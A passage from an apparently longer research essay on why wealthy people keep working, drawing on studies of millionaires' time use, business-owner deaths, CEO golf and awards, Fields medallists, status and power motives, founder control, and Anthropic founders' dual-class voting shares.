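More careful records give a lower figure. Pringle describes a study by Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School, who gathered 60,000 hours of data from chief executives. The executives worked 9.7 hours on an average weekday, and also worked on most weekends and on 70% of their days off. That is still a lot, but the study could include only people who hadn't quit. Kendzia and colleagues report that two of their 22 executives cut their hours after taking their companies public, which is consistent with an income effect.

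### Rich people nobody has heard of

Researchers can avoid the bias in coverage by sampling wealthy people, famous or not, and asking how they spend their time. Smeets, Whillans and colleagues did this in the Netherlands for *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* (2019). They compared 863 wealthy people with 1,232 members of the general population in one study, and 690 with 306 in another. The wealthy spent the same amount of time working as the general population.

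Millionaires and other people both had about 46% of their time for leisure, according to Business Insider's *Millionaires are happier than the average person* (2019). The millionaires spent 22% of their time on active leisure such as exercise, hobbies and volunteering, compared with 15.7% for other people, and they rested and watched television less. In the second study, they also spent more of their working time on tasks they had control over.

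Work took between 16% and 19% of people's time. A 40-hour job takes 24% of a 168-hour week, so both the millionaires and the comparison group probably included people who worked part-time or had stopped. Averages can also hide differences within a group. If half the millionaires had retired and the other half worked twice the comparison group's average hours, the two groups would have the same average.

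The equal averages could mean that a million euros doesn't change how much people work. Or driven people may be more likely to get rich and then work less once they are, so that the two effects cancel out. Rich people also tend to be older, and older people tend to work less, so if the millionaires were older than the comparison group, equal hours would mean that they worked more than others their age. According to PsyPost, the researchers warn that the Netherlands is a fairly equal country and that differences in time use could be larger elsewhere.

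American tax records cover many more people. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) linked 11 million private firms to their owners and studied pass-through businesses, whose profits go directly onto the owners' tax returns. About 140,000 owners of such firms had incomes above $1.6 million in 2014. Their typical firm has about 100 employees and is a regional car dealer, a drinks distributor or a large law firm. Few of its customers could name the owner.

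To find out how much of the profit depended on the owners themselves, the economists took 765 firms in which an owner under 65 with an income above $1 million had died between 2005 and 2010, and matched them with similar firms whose owners lived. Four years later, the firms that had lost an owner made $20,591 less profit a year for each worker they had employed before the death. The comparison firms made $38,401 per worker, so the loss was about 54%. The owners who died had held 66% of their firms on average. Dividing 54% by 66% gives an estimated fall of 82% if a firm lost all of its owners.

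An owner's sudden death disrupts a firm, which could itself reduce profits. Smith and colleagues therefore also looked at 5,312 firms that had paid a wage to at least one owner for four years and then stopped paying any owner, a pattern that suggests an orderly retirement. The estimated fall in profits was almost the same, at 82.5%. Some of these owners hadn't really retired, since 13% of the firms were paying an owner again four years later.

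So a great many rich Americans whom the press ignores do seem to matter to their businesses, but that doesn't show they work hard. Smith and colleagues include an owner's contacts, reputation and ability to extract favours in what the owner contributes. A car dealer who spends every afternoon at the club with the county's biggest buyer of vans may be essential to the firm's profits while doing little that most people would call work.

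Accounting also explains part of the fall in profits. An owner who manages a firm can take their pay as profit, while a hired replacement's salary counts as a cost, so profits would fall even if the replacement did the job equally well. Earlier studies, which mostly compared one chief executive with the next, found effects of only 10% to 25%.

By contrast, profits barely changed when an owner aged 75 or over died. Most owners of that age had probably stepped back already, although some may still have gone to the office every day without adding much. The profit data capture these quiet departures, which newspapers miss. Smith and colleagues also found that owners of more passive kinds of capital are much older than owners of these firms, as one would expect if many people run a business until their sixties and then live on the proceeds.

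By their estimate, 67% of Americans with incomes above $1 million get most of it from their own work, if three-quarters of pass-through profit counts as pay for work. The figure is a better guide to high earners than to people who could afford to stop working. Someone who sells a firm and puts $15 million into bonds at 4% gets $600,000 a year in interest and falls below the $1 million cutoff. A surgeon who earns more than $1 million but needs the income to pay a large mortgage is still counted. The share of very wealthy people who work could easily be lower than 67%.

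Long hours aren't universal among high earners either. Pringle reports that among full-time workers in 27 countries, the top tenth of earners worked on average about an hour a week less than the bottom tenth. In South Korea and South Africa, the top tenth worked at least seven hours less. In the United States, the top tenth worked more, at 46.6 hours a week compared with 42.4 for the bottom tenth, which fits the image of the hard-working American rich. Even there, the best-paid tenth of men worked 77 fewer hours in 2022 than in 2019, or about an hour and a half less each week.

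Comparisons of full-time workers leave out everyone who stopped working or went part-time, so they can't show how many did. Most people in the top tenth of earners also still need their salaries. These comparisons are mainly useful as evidence against the idea that people get to the top by working far longer than anyone else.

### Chief executives who stay and ease off

Some people keep a demanding job but stop giving it their full attention, so they still look committed from a distance. Golf provides an unusually good record of this because players with an official handicap report each round. *Shirking CEOs* (Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett, 2014) uses these records to study the leisure of chief executives at large American companies. The sample covered 363 of them from 2008 to 2012, according to Alpha Architect (2014).

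In the top quarter of observations, chief executives played at least 22 rounds of golf in a year. In those years, their companies' return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything a company owns) was more than one percentage point lower than at companies whose chief executives played less. Companies run by the most frequent golfers also had a market value almost 10% lower than similar firms.

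Causation could run in the other direction, since a chief executive whose company is doing badly might give up and play more golf. To address this, Biggerstaff and colleagues used good weather near headquarters, which lets people play more but shouldn't damage profits in any other way. The extra golf explained by the weather was still associated with lower returns. This is decent evidence that the golf, or the inattention that comes with it, did harm, though it would be misleading if companies in sunny places differed in some other way the researchers hadn't allowed for.

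If a round takes five hours with travel, 22 rounds a year take 110 hours, or about two hours a week. That seems too little time to lower a large company's return by a percentage point on its own. More likely, frequent golf is a sign that the chief executive has eased off in general. Executives do play some rounds with clients and bankers as part of their work, but if golf were mainly a way of doing business, playing more shouldn't be associated with worse results.

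The sample is also selective. It includes only chief executives who kept a handicap with the United States Golf Association, according to HeraldNet's *Ahem*. The companies in the study came from an index of 1,500 firms, so the sample leaves out at least three-quarters of their chief executives. If a quarter of the 363 golfers were heavy players, that is about 90 people, or roughly 6% of those firms' chief executives. This is a minimum for the share who eased off, because nobody keeps an official record of other leisure, such as sailing or long lunches.

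Chief executives who owned more of their company's stock played less golf, so money still seemed to affect how hard they worked even though they were already rich. Those who had held the job longer played more, though one would expect them to play less if people who dislike the work leave. If half of new chief executives had a 10% chance of quitting each year and the other half, who love the job, had a 1% chance, the second group would make up 87% of those remaining after 20 years. The golf records suggest that other things outweigh this effect.

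Job security may be one reason some chief executives shirk, as with the heirs who run family firms. *FORE! An Analysis of CEO Shirking* (2017) reports that boards were more likely to replace new chief executives who shirked, while those with long tenures or less independent boards seemed to avoid discipline. Age could also contribute, since a man of 66 may want more afternoons off than he did at 50.

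In *Where are the shareholders' mansions?*, Liu and Yermack (2007) traced the main homes of nearly all the chief executives of S&P 500 companies in office at the end of 2004. The 488 homes they found had a median value of $2.7 million, according to CBS News. Nearly 10% of the chief executives lived on or next to a golf course.

Liu and Yermack considered two explanations for why a chief executive might buy a huge house. Because such a house is slow and expensive to sell, the buyer may plan to stay and be confident about the company. Or the buyer may feel safe in the job and intend to enjoy the house. Share prices fitted the second explanation better. According to Management-Issues' *Beware the power of bricks and mortar*, companies' shares fell by an average of 1.7% in the year after their chief executives bought homes of more than 10,000 square feet or on at least 10 acres, but rose by about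 6% when the homes were more modest. PLANSPONSOR reports that over three years, the shares of companies whose chief executives bought very large homes did 25% worse than the S&P 500.

Yermack told the Wall Street Journal that the mansion itself probably isn't to blame, and that whatever makes a chief executive want one is hard to observe. Other explanations don't involve laziness. People can best afford a mansion after several very good years, which tend not to last. A chief executive may also know that trouble is coming. In the same study, companies did worse after their chief executives sold shares to pay for a house, even though these sales were often small compared with what the executives owned, which looks more like inside knowledge than executives working less to enjoy their homes.

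Liu and Yermack also cite Malmendier and Tate, who found that companies performed below average after the business press gave their chief executives awards. Perhaps admiration satisfied some of the ambition that had made the executives work so hard. But the awards follow exceptional years, so some decline would be likely even if the winners worked as hard as ever.

Both studies measured effort indirectly, through golf records and house sizes, rather than by counting hours at work. The golf study is stronger because of its weather test. Its findings make it hard to argue that everyone who stays in a top job is indifferent to leisure.

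### How much of the pattern is left

Correcting for press coverage requires knowing how much more likely a working founder is to be covered than one who left. If 350 of every 356 founders in the news are working and that ratio is 10, then 85% of all founders work. If the ratio is 25, as in the earlier example, the share is 70%, and if it is 100, the share is only 37%. None of these ratios is absurd, so news coverage alone can't show whether most very rich founders keep working.

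Samples that don't depend on fame suggest that a large share of rich people work without needing to, but at a fairly ordinary pace. The Dutch millionaires worked as much as everyone else on average, so they could include both retired people and obsessive workers. American business owners under 65 usually matter a great deal to their firms, while those over 75 rarely do. There is much less support for the claim that great success comes with an inability to stop, since many owners retire and some chief executives play golf instead of working.

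The pattern is most reliable among people who now run very large organizations. Reaching such a job may require several steps that each favour driven people, and those who tired of it have had many chances to leave. Those who remain are therefore more committed on average than rich people in general, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a fortune would affect anyone else.

For people with hundreds of millions, a much better estimate of how many keep working is possible in principle. Researchers could list every founder who sold a company or took one public for more than $100 million in a particular year, and check what each was doing ten years later. They would have to compile the list from records of the sales and public offerings, so that it included founders who had left public view as well as those who were still well known.

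## Status and the wish to rank above others

Status may keep people at the top of large organizations in their jobs once they have more money than they can spend. Psychologists usually define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person gets from others. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviewed research from several social sciences and concluded that people in general want status badly and put great effort into managing it.

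Material wants tend to run out, because one person can use only so many houses. The wish for rank is different, because rank depends on what other people have. Suppose a founder with $5 billion is the third richest among her friends. If all their fortunes double, she is still third. But if the two friends just behind her go from $4 billion to $12 billion, she drops to fifth, even though her own fortune has doubled to $10 billion.

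### Respect, or more respect than other people get

*Striving for superiority* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2016) tested whether people care how much respect others get, or only how much they get themselves. In groups of five, 226 students rated one another's status based on personality scores. The researchers then told each student that the group had rated them either 6 or 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that the rest of the group had averaged either 6 or 4. These ratings were made up. The students then answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life.

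Students who got a 6 felt better when the others had a 4 than when everyone had a 6, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When everyone in a group had the same score, students felt no better with a 6 than with a 4, so being respected made them feel better only if they were respected more than the others.

Anderson and Hildreth then asked 715 people online to choose between two imaginary groups. In group A, their own status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In group B, everyone else's would average 4. Each person saw one version of group B, and in most people's version their own status would be below 5.

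Suppose people value x/y^g, where x is their own status, y is the average status of the others, and g is the weight they put on being ahead. If g is 0, they care only about their own level, and if g is 1, they care only about how it compares with other people's. The two groups are equally attractive when 5/6^g = x/4^g, which gives:

g = ln(x/5) / ln(4/6)

Someone who chooses group B therefore has a g at least as high as the one in the middle column.

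| Own status in group B | Weight g that makes A and B equal | Share who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% |

About half the participants would give up nearly a whole point of respect to be slightly above average instead of a point below it. Across all the versions, the average weight was 0.52, so people cared about their relative and absolute status roughly equally. That is less competitive than the students' moods suggested. Anderson and Hildreth think people may have played down their rivalry to look nicer, but the question is also strange, since few people know what a tenth of a point of status feels like. A quarter of those offered the first version turned down a chance to overtake the others without giving anything up, either out of generosity or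 because they weren't paying attention.

Neither study found that the preference was limited to narcissists, men or any other group it measured. The participants were students and online survey-takers, not billionaires, but if the wish to be ahead is this common, we don't need a special psychology to explain it in billionaires.

A relative want can still be satisfied, because someone who is already first has no rank left to gain. The motive can persist if people change whom they compare themselves with, as when the richest man in Omaha starts measuring himself against the richest men in the country. It can also persist if they have to defend their position. In the work model, status gives a reason to work only if it depends on working. A founder may have to keep working because the company's market share can disappear within a few years of the founder losing interest, whereas a Nobel laureate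 keeps the prize without doing any more work.

### Wealth as a score

Money is a convenient measure of rank because it can be counted and magazines publish rankings of the richest people. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, came to this idea from a puzzle about saving. In the standard theory, people save to spend later. Carroll simulated households that behave this way and compared them with American survey data. The richest 1% of actual households held far more wealth relative to their incomes than the simulated households, even when he made the latter extremely patient. The richest households also showed no sign of running down their wealth in old age.

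Providing for children does not seem to be the main reason the very rich save. Only 2% of the richest households in a 1992 survey called leaving an inheritance their most important reason to save. Among the wealthy elderly who had no children, almost none said they usually spent more than their income. Tax records of people who died in 1982 show that those without children left about as much as those with children.

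Carroll concluded that the simplest model to fit these facts is one in which people value wealth for itself. In his example, a person with lifetime wealth w spends c and keeps the rest, k, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

−1/c + ln(1 + k)

The first term is the satisfaction from spending, and the second is the satisfaction from having. One more unit of spending adds 1/c² to satisfaction, and one more unit kept adds 1/(1 + k). Anyone who keeps something chooses amounts that make these equal, so k = c² − 1. The units are arbitrary, so the important result is how the share kept changes as people get richer.

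| Lifetime wealth | Spent | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |
| 10,099 | 100 | 9,999 | 99% |

Everyone in the table has the same tastes, but the poorest person spends everything and seems not to care about wealth, while the richest keeps almost all of it and seems obsessed. In the model, the rich don't have to be unusually greedy for this to happen. The appeal of owning more only has to fade more slowly than the appeal of spending more, which fades fast. Carroll calculated that when Bill Gates had about $40 billion, he would have had to spend over $10 million a day just to stop his fortune from growing, assuming a 10% return.

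The oil tycoon H. L. Hunt, once the richest man in the world, thought that anyone with $200,000 a year was for practical purposes as well off as he was. Carroll quotes his explanation for carrying on: "Money's just a way of keeping score. It's the game that matters."

The weakness of this approach is that economists can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour, an objection Carroll takes from the economist Joan Robinson. He answers that rich people and those who write about them describe their motives in much the same terms. But these descriptions cover status, power, philanthropy and pride in doing a job well, and Carroll argues that saving data can't distinguish these motives, because each would lead a rich person to hold on to wealth. Francis (2008) showed that a fuller model with the same kind of preference can reproduce much of the concentration of wealth in the United States,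 which makes it more plausible that some such motive exists but doesn't show which one.

The model also explains why people save, but not, by itself, why they keep working. Someone who only wants a large fortune can buy an index fund and stop working. The wish for higher status is a reason to keep working if work increases the fortune faster than the fund would, or if only earned money brings status. Hunt's remark about the game suggests that the money must be earned, and few heirs boast of their inheritance as an achievement.

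### Whether anyone gets enough

*The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps, 2020) found that having high status increases people's desire for status rather than satisfying it. Two of the rich men in Carroll's paper, Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson, behaved similarly about money. Each promised himself that he would retire at a certain sum, but kept going when he reached it.

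A stronger wish for status among those who have it could mean that they have acquired a taste for it, fear losing it, or now have more of it seemingly within reach. Each motive would lead to different behaviour. Someone afraid of losing his position might relax if it were guaranteed for life, while someone with an acquired taste for status would look for something else to win.

Wanting more status seems to be no less unpleasant for people who already have it. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who thought they had high status tended to have better psychological health, while people who aspired to more tended to have worse. The link between aspiration and worse health was no weaker among people who already felt well regarded. These are correlations, and anxious people may want more status as reassurance.

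Most people seem to think they could have enough money. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would want in it. The options were prizes in hypothetical lotteries, from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before. All the lotteries had the same odds, so nobody had a reason to choose a smaller prize because it seemed easier to win (ZME Science, *How much money do you need for an ideal life*).

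In 86% of the countries surveyed, most people chose $10 million or less for their ideal life. Even $1 million was enough for many, though for a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78, it comes to only $25,000 a year, according to Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life*.

Between 8% and 39% of people in each country chose the full $100 billion. Bain and Bongiorno found that these people tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people put more weight on the group and accept differences in power more readily, though Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China fits that description and had few of them. A country's level of development made no difference.

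At the time of the survey, $100 billion would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Some people who chose it may have wanted to be the richest more than they wanted the money, and others may have planned to give it away, but the survey can't distinguish between them. It also can't show that the majority would have stopped at $10 million, since Carnegie would presumably have named a modest figure too when he was young.

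According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, economists objected that older research had already shown that people's wants are insatiable. They pointed to an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991, in which people who got what they wanted soon wanted something else. Bain and Bongiorno reply in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* that the earlier analyses used highly selective parts of the data.

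How common unlimited wants are among the very rich depends less on the size of the minority who have them than on how likely that minority is to get very rich. If, say, a fifth of people have unlimited wants and are three times as likely as others to get very rich, selection alone makes them 43% of the very rich.

### Chief executives who win awards

In surveys, people only guess how they would feel, but researchers can see what people do after an award brings them a lot of recognition. Company results tend to be weak after press awards, though this could just be a return to normal.

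Malmendier and Tate (2009), in *Superstar CEOs*, compared chief executives who won awards from magazines such as Business Week and Financial World with others who had been about as likely to win. They estimated each chief executive's chance of winning from the company's size, industry and past share returns and the executive's age, sex and tenure, then paired each of 264 winners with the loser whose estimated chance was closest. Since the losers had also had excellent years, a return to normal performance should have affected both groups.

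Over the next three years, the winners' shares did 15% to 26% worse than the losers'. The 15% estimate is probably safer because it uses matching to remove a difference in the main comparison, where the winners' shares had risen faster in the years before the award. Profits relative to assets also fell by more at the winners' companies, but Malmendier and Tate couldn't rule out that this difference was due to chance.

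The winners' total pay rose by 44% in the year of the award, almost entirely in shares and options, while the losers' pay didn't rise significantly. The winners also became busier outside the company. In a typical year, about one chief executive in 270 published a book, but those with three or more past awards were over three times as likely to do so. Among award winners, 6.8% sat on at least five outside boards, compared with 3.2% of other chief executives. Winners were also slightly better at golf, though Malmendier and Tate couldn't tell whether they had been just as good before winning.

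The evidence on books and boards is weaker than the evidence on share prices. Few chief executives write books or sit on outside boards, and the results are not statistically significant under a stricter test that allows for repeated observations of the same company. Malmendier and Tate also had no record of working hours, so they couldn't tell how much of the winners' effort moved to other projects and how much stopped.

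An executive who writes a memoir and joins a fifth board still seems to want admiration. Andrew Grove of Intel wrote three books in the period, including a memoir that Amazon advertised as the story of "a true American hero". The award probably opened up new sources of regard that were more fun than running the company. Winners also became more likely to report profits that exactly matched analysts' forecasts, which Malmendier and Tate take as a sign of massaging the figures. An executive who no longer cared about his reputation would have less reason to do that.

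The harm appeared only at companies whose rules made it hard for shareholders to remove management. At companies with strong shareholder rights, winners did slightly better than losers, though the difference could be chance. So recognition doesn't inevitably ruin a chief executive's performance, as long as someone can still hold them accountable. Malmendier and Tate leave open whether awards change what executives want or let them do what they always wanted. The second explanation seems to fit the results better, since a real loss of ambition should also hurt performance at well-governed companies, unless their boards are very good at masking the effect.

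### Mathematicians who win the Fields Medal

The Fields Medal is the most prestigious prize in mathematics. A committee awards it every four years to two to four people. No winner may have turned 40 before the start of that year. These rules exclude some people for reasons unrelated to their work. Oded Schramm was born three weeks too early to qualify, and his obituary said he would almost certainly have won otherwise.

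Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Prizes and Productivity*, used this arbitrariness to compare 47 medallists with a group of contenders. They began with mathematicians who had won one of six other major prizes but not the medal. Winners of the four prizes that each cover a single area of mathematics counted only if they had won before age 40. Of the 86 eligible winners with known birth dates, Borjas and Doran kept the 43 whose early work other mathematicians had cited most.

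The medallists and the contenders both published three to four papers a year until the medal was awarded or the contender became too old to win it. The contenders then carried on at about the same rate, while the medallists published roughly 20% less than expected from their own record and the contenders' output. The medallists took on slightly fewer students. Borjas and Doran also found that the medallists' papers drew fewer citations and that the medallists became less likely to write one of the year's most cited papers, so they hadn't simply swapped many ordinary papers for a few great ones.

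The medallists put part of their effort into other subjects. Borjas and Doran sorted papers into 73 fields and counted a paper as unfamiliar if it lay outside the author's two main early fields and the fields closest to them. Before the medal, about 5% of papers by both medallists and contenders were unfamiliar. Afterwards the share rose to 25% for the medallists and 10% for the contenders.

Entering a new field takes time, and this gives a rough estimate of how much effort moved. The medal raised the chance that a paper was in an unfamiliar field by about 15 percentage points. At four papers a year, that is 0.6 extra unfamiliar papers, and each took about 0.2 years longer to produce:

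0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years

Medallists spent about 12% of their year learning new subjects. Output fell by 24% on the measure Borjas and Doran used for this comparison, so this learning accounts for around half of the decline. The rest may be due to leisure, but it could also be due to committees, lectures and interviews, which publication records don't show.

Stephen Smale is the best-known example of a Fields medallist who changed direction. After he solved a famous problem in the topology of higher dimensions, a young physicist was astonished to hear that he was working on oscillators, such as pendulums and springs, which physics students study early on. A less celebrated mathematician might have looked foolish for taking up such a basic subject. Smale's work on oscillators helped found the mathematics of chaos.

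These results fit the idea that the wish for rank had partly motivated the winners. Nobody can take the medal away, and mathematics has no greater honour, so after winning it they were free to follow their curiosity. But the medal also brings job offers and research money, so Borjas and Doran describe its effect as a wealth effect in a broad sense. Output also fell by only a fifth, so the winners kept doing most of their earlier work even after they had the medal.

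Other prizes may work differently. Borjas and Doran cite a study by Chan and colleagues in which economists became more productive after winning the John Bates Clark Medal. They suspect that committees in economics can recognise a promising line of research before it produces results, and so pick people who are about to do well anyway. A mathematician trying to prove a famous conjecture, by contrast, has nothing to show until the proof is correct.

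### A founder who capped his fortune

A wish to rank above others in wealth doesn't seem to explain why Brian O'Kelley still works. He sold his advertising technology company, AppNexus, to AT&T for $1.6 billion in 2018, according to Royle's *A Gen Xer sold his company for $1.6 billion*. He and his wife worked out how much would be enough, doubled it, and gave away the rest, which left them with less than $100 million. He is now building his third start-up, Scope3, which sells data on supply chain emissions, and says he will give away whatever he makes from it.

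O'Kelley owned about 10% of AppNexus, so his share of the sale was around $160 million before tax. He has never had to turn down a billion dollars, and his promise about Scope3 will cost him nothing unless the company succeeds. Still, he has been working for years on a company from which he doesn't expect to keep any money, and a desire for personal wealth alone can't explain that.

Status could still explain why O'Kelley keeps working. A successful third company would impress other founders whoever ended up with the proceeds, and giving away a fortune earns a kind of respect that keeping it doesn't. He may not be thinking about any of this, but his own account wouldn't tell us for certain, because people have good reason not to admit that they want status. *Be careful what you wish for* (2024) reports that groups give less status to those who seem to be after it. Interviews in which founders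 credit their long hours to a mission are therefore weak evidence against the status motive.

### Whose regard counts

The Fields Medal has more prestige than the Abel Prize, also in mathematics, although it came with about $15,000 and the Abel with nearly $1 million. The Fields Medal's organisers attribute its prestige to the quality of the previous winners.

Being well regarded by people one knows also seems to matter more for happiness than being rich or having a prestigious job. Anderson, Kraus and colleagues note that socioeconomic status (things like income and education) is only weakly related to life satisfaction. Across four studies, they found that the respect and admiration people had in face-to-face groups, such as their friends or colleagues, had a stronger effect.

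People who seek status therefore seem to want visible respect from those whose opinion matters to them. Wealth brings status only to the extent that those people know and care about it, so a secret fortune would bring none. A founder may ignore praise from strangers but worry about what a few rivals think of his latest product. The people he wants to impress can also change as he rises, which may be why Carnegie's target stopped being enough once he had reached it.

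Regard can affect how people feel even if it isn't real, as long as they believe it. The students in Anderson and Hildreth's experiment felt better or worse because of ratings that nobody had given them, so flattery and simulated audiences are worth taking seriously as substitutes for real regard. But the students had known the supposed raters for less than an hour and had no way to check the ratings. A chief executive can usually tell from what his rivals do with their own money whether they are worried.

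## Power, control and the cost of leaving office

People may also hold on to power because they fear what would happen without it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued this in *Leviathan* (1651), where he attributed to everyone a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power". By power he meant any means a person has now of getting what they want later, so money, friends and reputation all count. He thought that even someone content with a moderate amount may seek more, because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have.

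Suppose two landowners each have enough land and neither wants the other's. Each knows the other could hire armed men, so each hires a few as a precaution, which gives the other a reason to hire more. Similarly, a founder who is happy with the size of her company may still buy a small competitor, because a larger rival might otherwise buy it and undercut her.

Hobbes also thought that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Because nobody can be sure who these people are, even a few of them can make everyone else seek power for protection. An observer who sees someone accumulating power therefore can't tell whether they enjoy it or are afraid.

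The work model from earlier has no term for this fear. Call it c, the loss a person can expect from leaving, such as a fortune seized or a company broken up. Someone who no longer needs the pay then stays in a job if:

s + p + a + c > d

The other letters have the same meanings as before but now apply to the whole job. If c is large enough, a person will stay even if the job brings no status, power or enjoyment.

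### Scoring the wish for power

The psychologists David McClelland and David Winter doubted that people could accurately report their desire for power in a questionnaire, so they looked for it in stories that people made up. Participants see several pictures, such as one of a ship's captain talking to another man, and spend roughly five minutes writing a story about each. A trained scorer then counts the passages in which a character tries to control, persuade or impress someone, or gives unsolicited help.

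For *The Power Motive* (1973), Winter showed some business students a film of President Kennedy's inauguration, which probably aroused their wish for power, and showed others a neutral film. He then compared the two groups' stories and included the themes that were more common after the Kennedy film in his scoring system.

Trained scorers of picture-story tests usually agree closely about the same story, but a person's score can change a lot from one sitting to the next. A review by Schultheiss and Pang (2007) put the correlation between two sittings at about 0.6 after a week and a little under 0.4 after a year. With a correlation of 0.4, someone who scores higher than 98% of people this year should score higher than only about 79% next year, on average. Scores may change partly because people avoid writing the same story twice, but the test is still too crude to show whether a particular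 founder loves power.

Scores also barely correlate with how much people say in questionnaires that they want power. Defenders of the test reply that it measures an unconscious motive, while questionnaires measure a conscious one. That may be right, but the correlation could also be weak because the test measures something other than a desire for power.

The test is better at predicting outcomes for groups of people. McClelland and Boyatzis (1982) used stories that 237 managers had written when they joined the telephone company AT&T. Some managers showed at least a moderate power motive, less interest in being liked and signs of self-restraint, measured by how often they used the word "not". These managers had risen further 8 and 16 years later. The pattern didn't predict promotion in technical jobs, where managers may depend more on expertise than on influence.

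The AT&T study is some evidence that large organizations are more likely to promote people who want power. But the managers needed their salaries, so the study can't show whether people who want power keep working when they don't need the money.

### Influence over others or freedom from them

A powerful job can give someone both influence over other people and autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. The psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues (2016) separated the two in nine studies across Europe, the United States and India. People wanted power more when they saw it as a source of autonomy, but seeing it as a source of influence made no such difference.

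Lammers and colleagues found that gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for more power, while gaining influence didn't. They concluded that people mostly want power so that they can run their own lives.

If this is true of the very rich, it makes their behaviour harder to explain. A founder who sells her company for $500 million never needs a boss again, so her wish for power should be largely satisfied and p in the model should be small. By contrast, independence alone does not satisfy someone who wants influence, because she can spend every day as she likes and still have nobody to direct.

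Running something may even reduce a person's freedom. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined new data on 298 people with existing data on 498. People who lacked autonomy tended to lack influence too, but those with a lot of influence didn't have especially high autonomy. This is plausible for a chief executive, whose week is full of meetings with investors, regulators and customers that she can't skip, and a billionaire in that position who mainly wanted freedom would often do better to resign.

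So a person who is already independent and keeps a demanding job probably has another motive, or doesn't feel independent. The average participant in the nine studies may also be a poor guide to founders. Most people have a boss and have never directed a large organization, so they know what more freedom would be like but may not know what more influence would give them. The minority who want influence for itself could be much more common at the top, as the AT&T results suggest.

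The two lines of research are also hard to combine. *Implicit motives and basic psychological needs* (Schüler, Baumann and colleagues, 2018) treats the power motive, as measured from stories, and the need for autonomy as concepts that don't correspond to each other. Someone could score high on the power motive and also care a great deal about autonomy, so evidence that autonomy satisfies most people doesn't show that it would satisfy someone with a strong power motive.

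Distrust could keep a rich person from feeling independent. In *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, Stavrova (2023) argues that cynics may want power because it makes them less dependent on people they expect to exploit them, which is close to Hobbes's reasoning. But if cynics rarely acquire power, as the title states, fear may be a less common motive among people who hold power than among people who want it. However, a high position could make a trusting person more suspicious, because other people want to take it.

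### What founders give up to stay in charge

Founders often have to choose between owning part of something bigger and controlling something smaller. To grow, a young company needs money and experienced managers, and investors commonly ask for board seats in return for their money. Noam Wasserman, who studies founders, calls this a choice between being rich and being king.

Most founders don't run their companies for long. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), Wasserman reports on 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. When the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter led their company when it went public. Investors forced out four in five of those who stepped down. The founders still running giant companies are therefore those who remain after most founders, including many who wanted to stay, have been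 replaced.

Control also appears to cost money. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), Wasserman used data on 6,130 American start-ups and counted two levels of control, holding the post of chief executive and controlling the board. Each level a founder kept went with a company value 17.1% to 22.0% lower. For a founder who keeps both, the company's value as a share of what it would otherwise be is:

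(1 − 0.171)² = 0.69, or (1 − 0.220)² = 0.61

So a company that would be worth $100 million under other people's control would be worth $61 million to $69 million under the founder's. A founder who gave up control and owned 30% of the company would have $30 million. To have as much while keeping control, she would need to own 44% to 49%. That is possible, because founders who raise less money from investors also sell fewer shares, so they lose less than the company does.

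Wasserman's explanation is that founders who insist on control can't attract the people and money they need. But a company's value could also affect who controls it. Investors compete hardest for board seats at promising companies, while the founder of a less promising one may keep control because nobody else wants it. Some founders also believe they are the best person for the job, and would choose control even if they cared only about money. So the estimates are probably an upper limit on how much money founders knowingly give up for control.

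### Anthropic's founders sell shares and keep votes

At Anthropic, the founders' wealth and their control of the company have become almost completely separate. Before the listing, each of the seven founders owned about 240 million shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. Each sold about 3.38 million shares, or 1.4% of that holding, according to Huxiu. That matches Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which existing shareholders offered 23,648,646 shares, exactly seven times 3,378,378.

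The 80% pledge by Anthropic's seven founders covers far more than they have sold. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values it at $112 billion. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the company describes the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable. If all seven keep it, each will still have nearly $4 billion, so it won't affect how comfortably they live.

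Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single Class F share, which belongs to a company they own. The share pays no dividend and carries no other economic rights. Issuing more ordinary stock doesn't dilute its voting power, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

A founder who meets certain other conditions can keep a say over the Class F share while holding only 2% of the ordinary shares they held when the listing was completed. At the offer price, that 2% is worth about $390 million per founder, or $2.7 billion for all seven. Since the offer valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, the founders could in principle hold 50.1% of the votes with less than 0.2% of the company. Huxiu reports a warning in the prospectus that the founders' interests could diverge from those of other shareholders as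 the founders sell or give away their stock.

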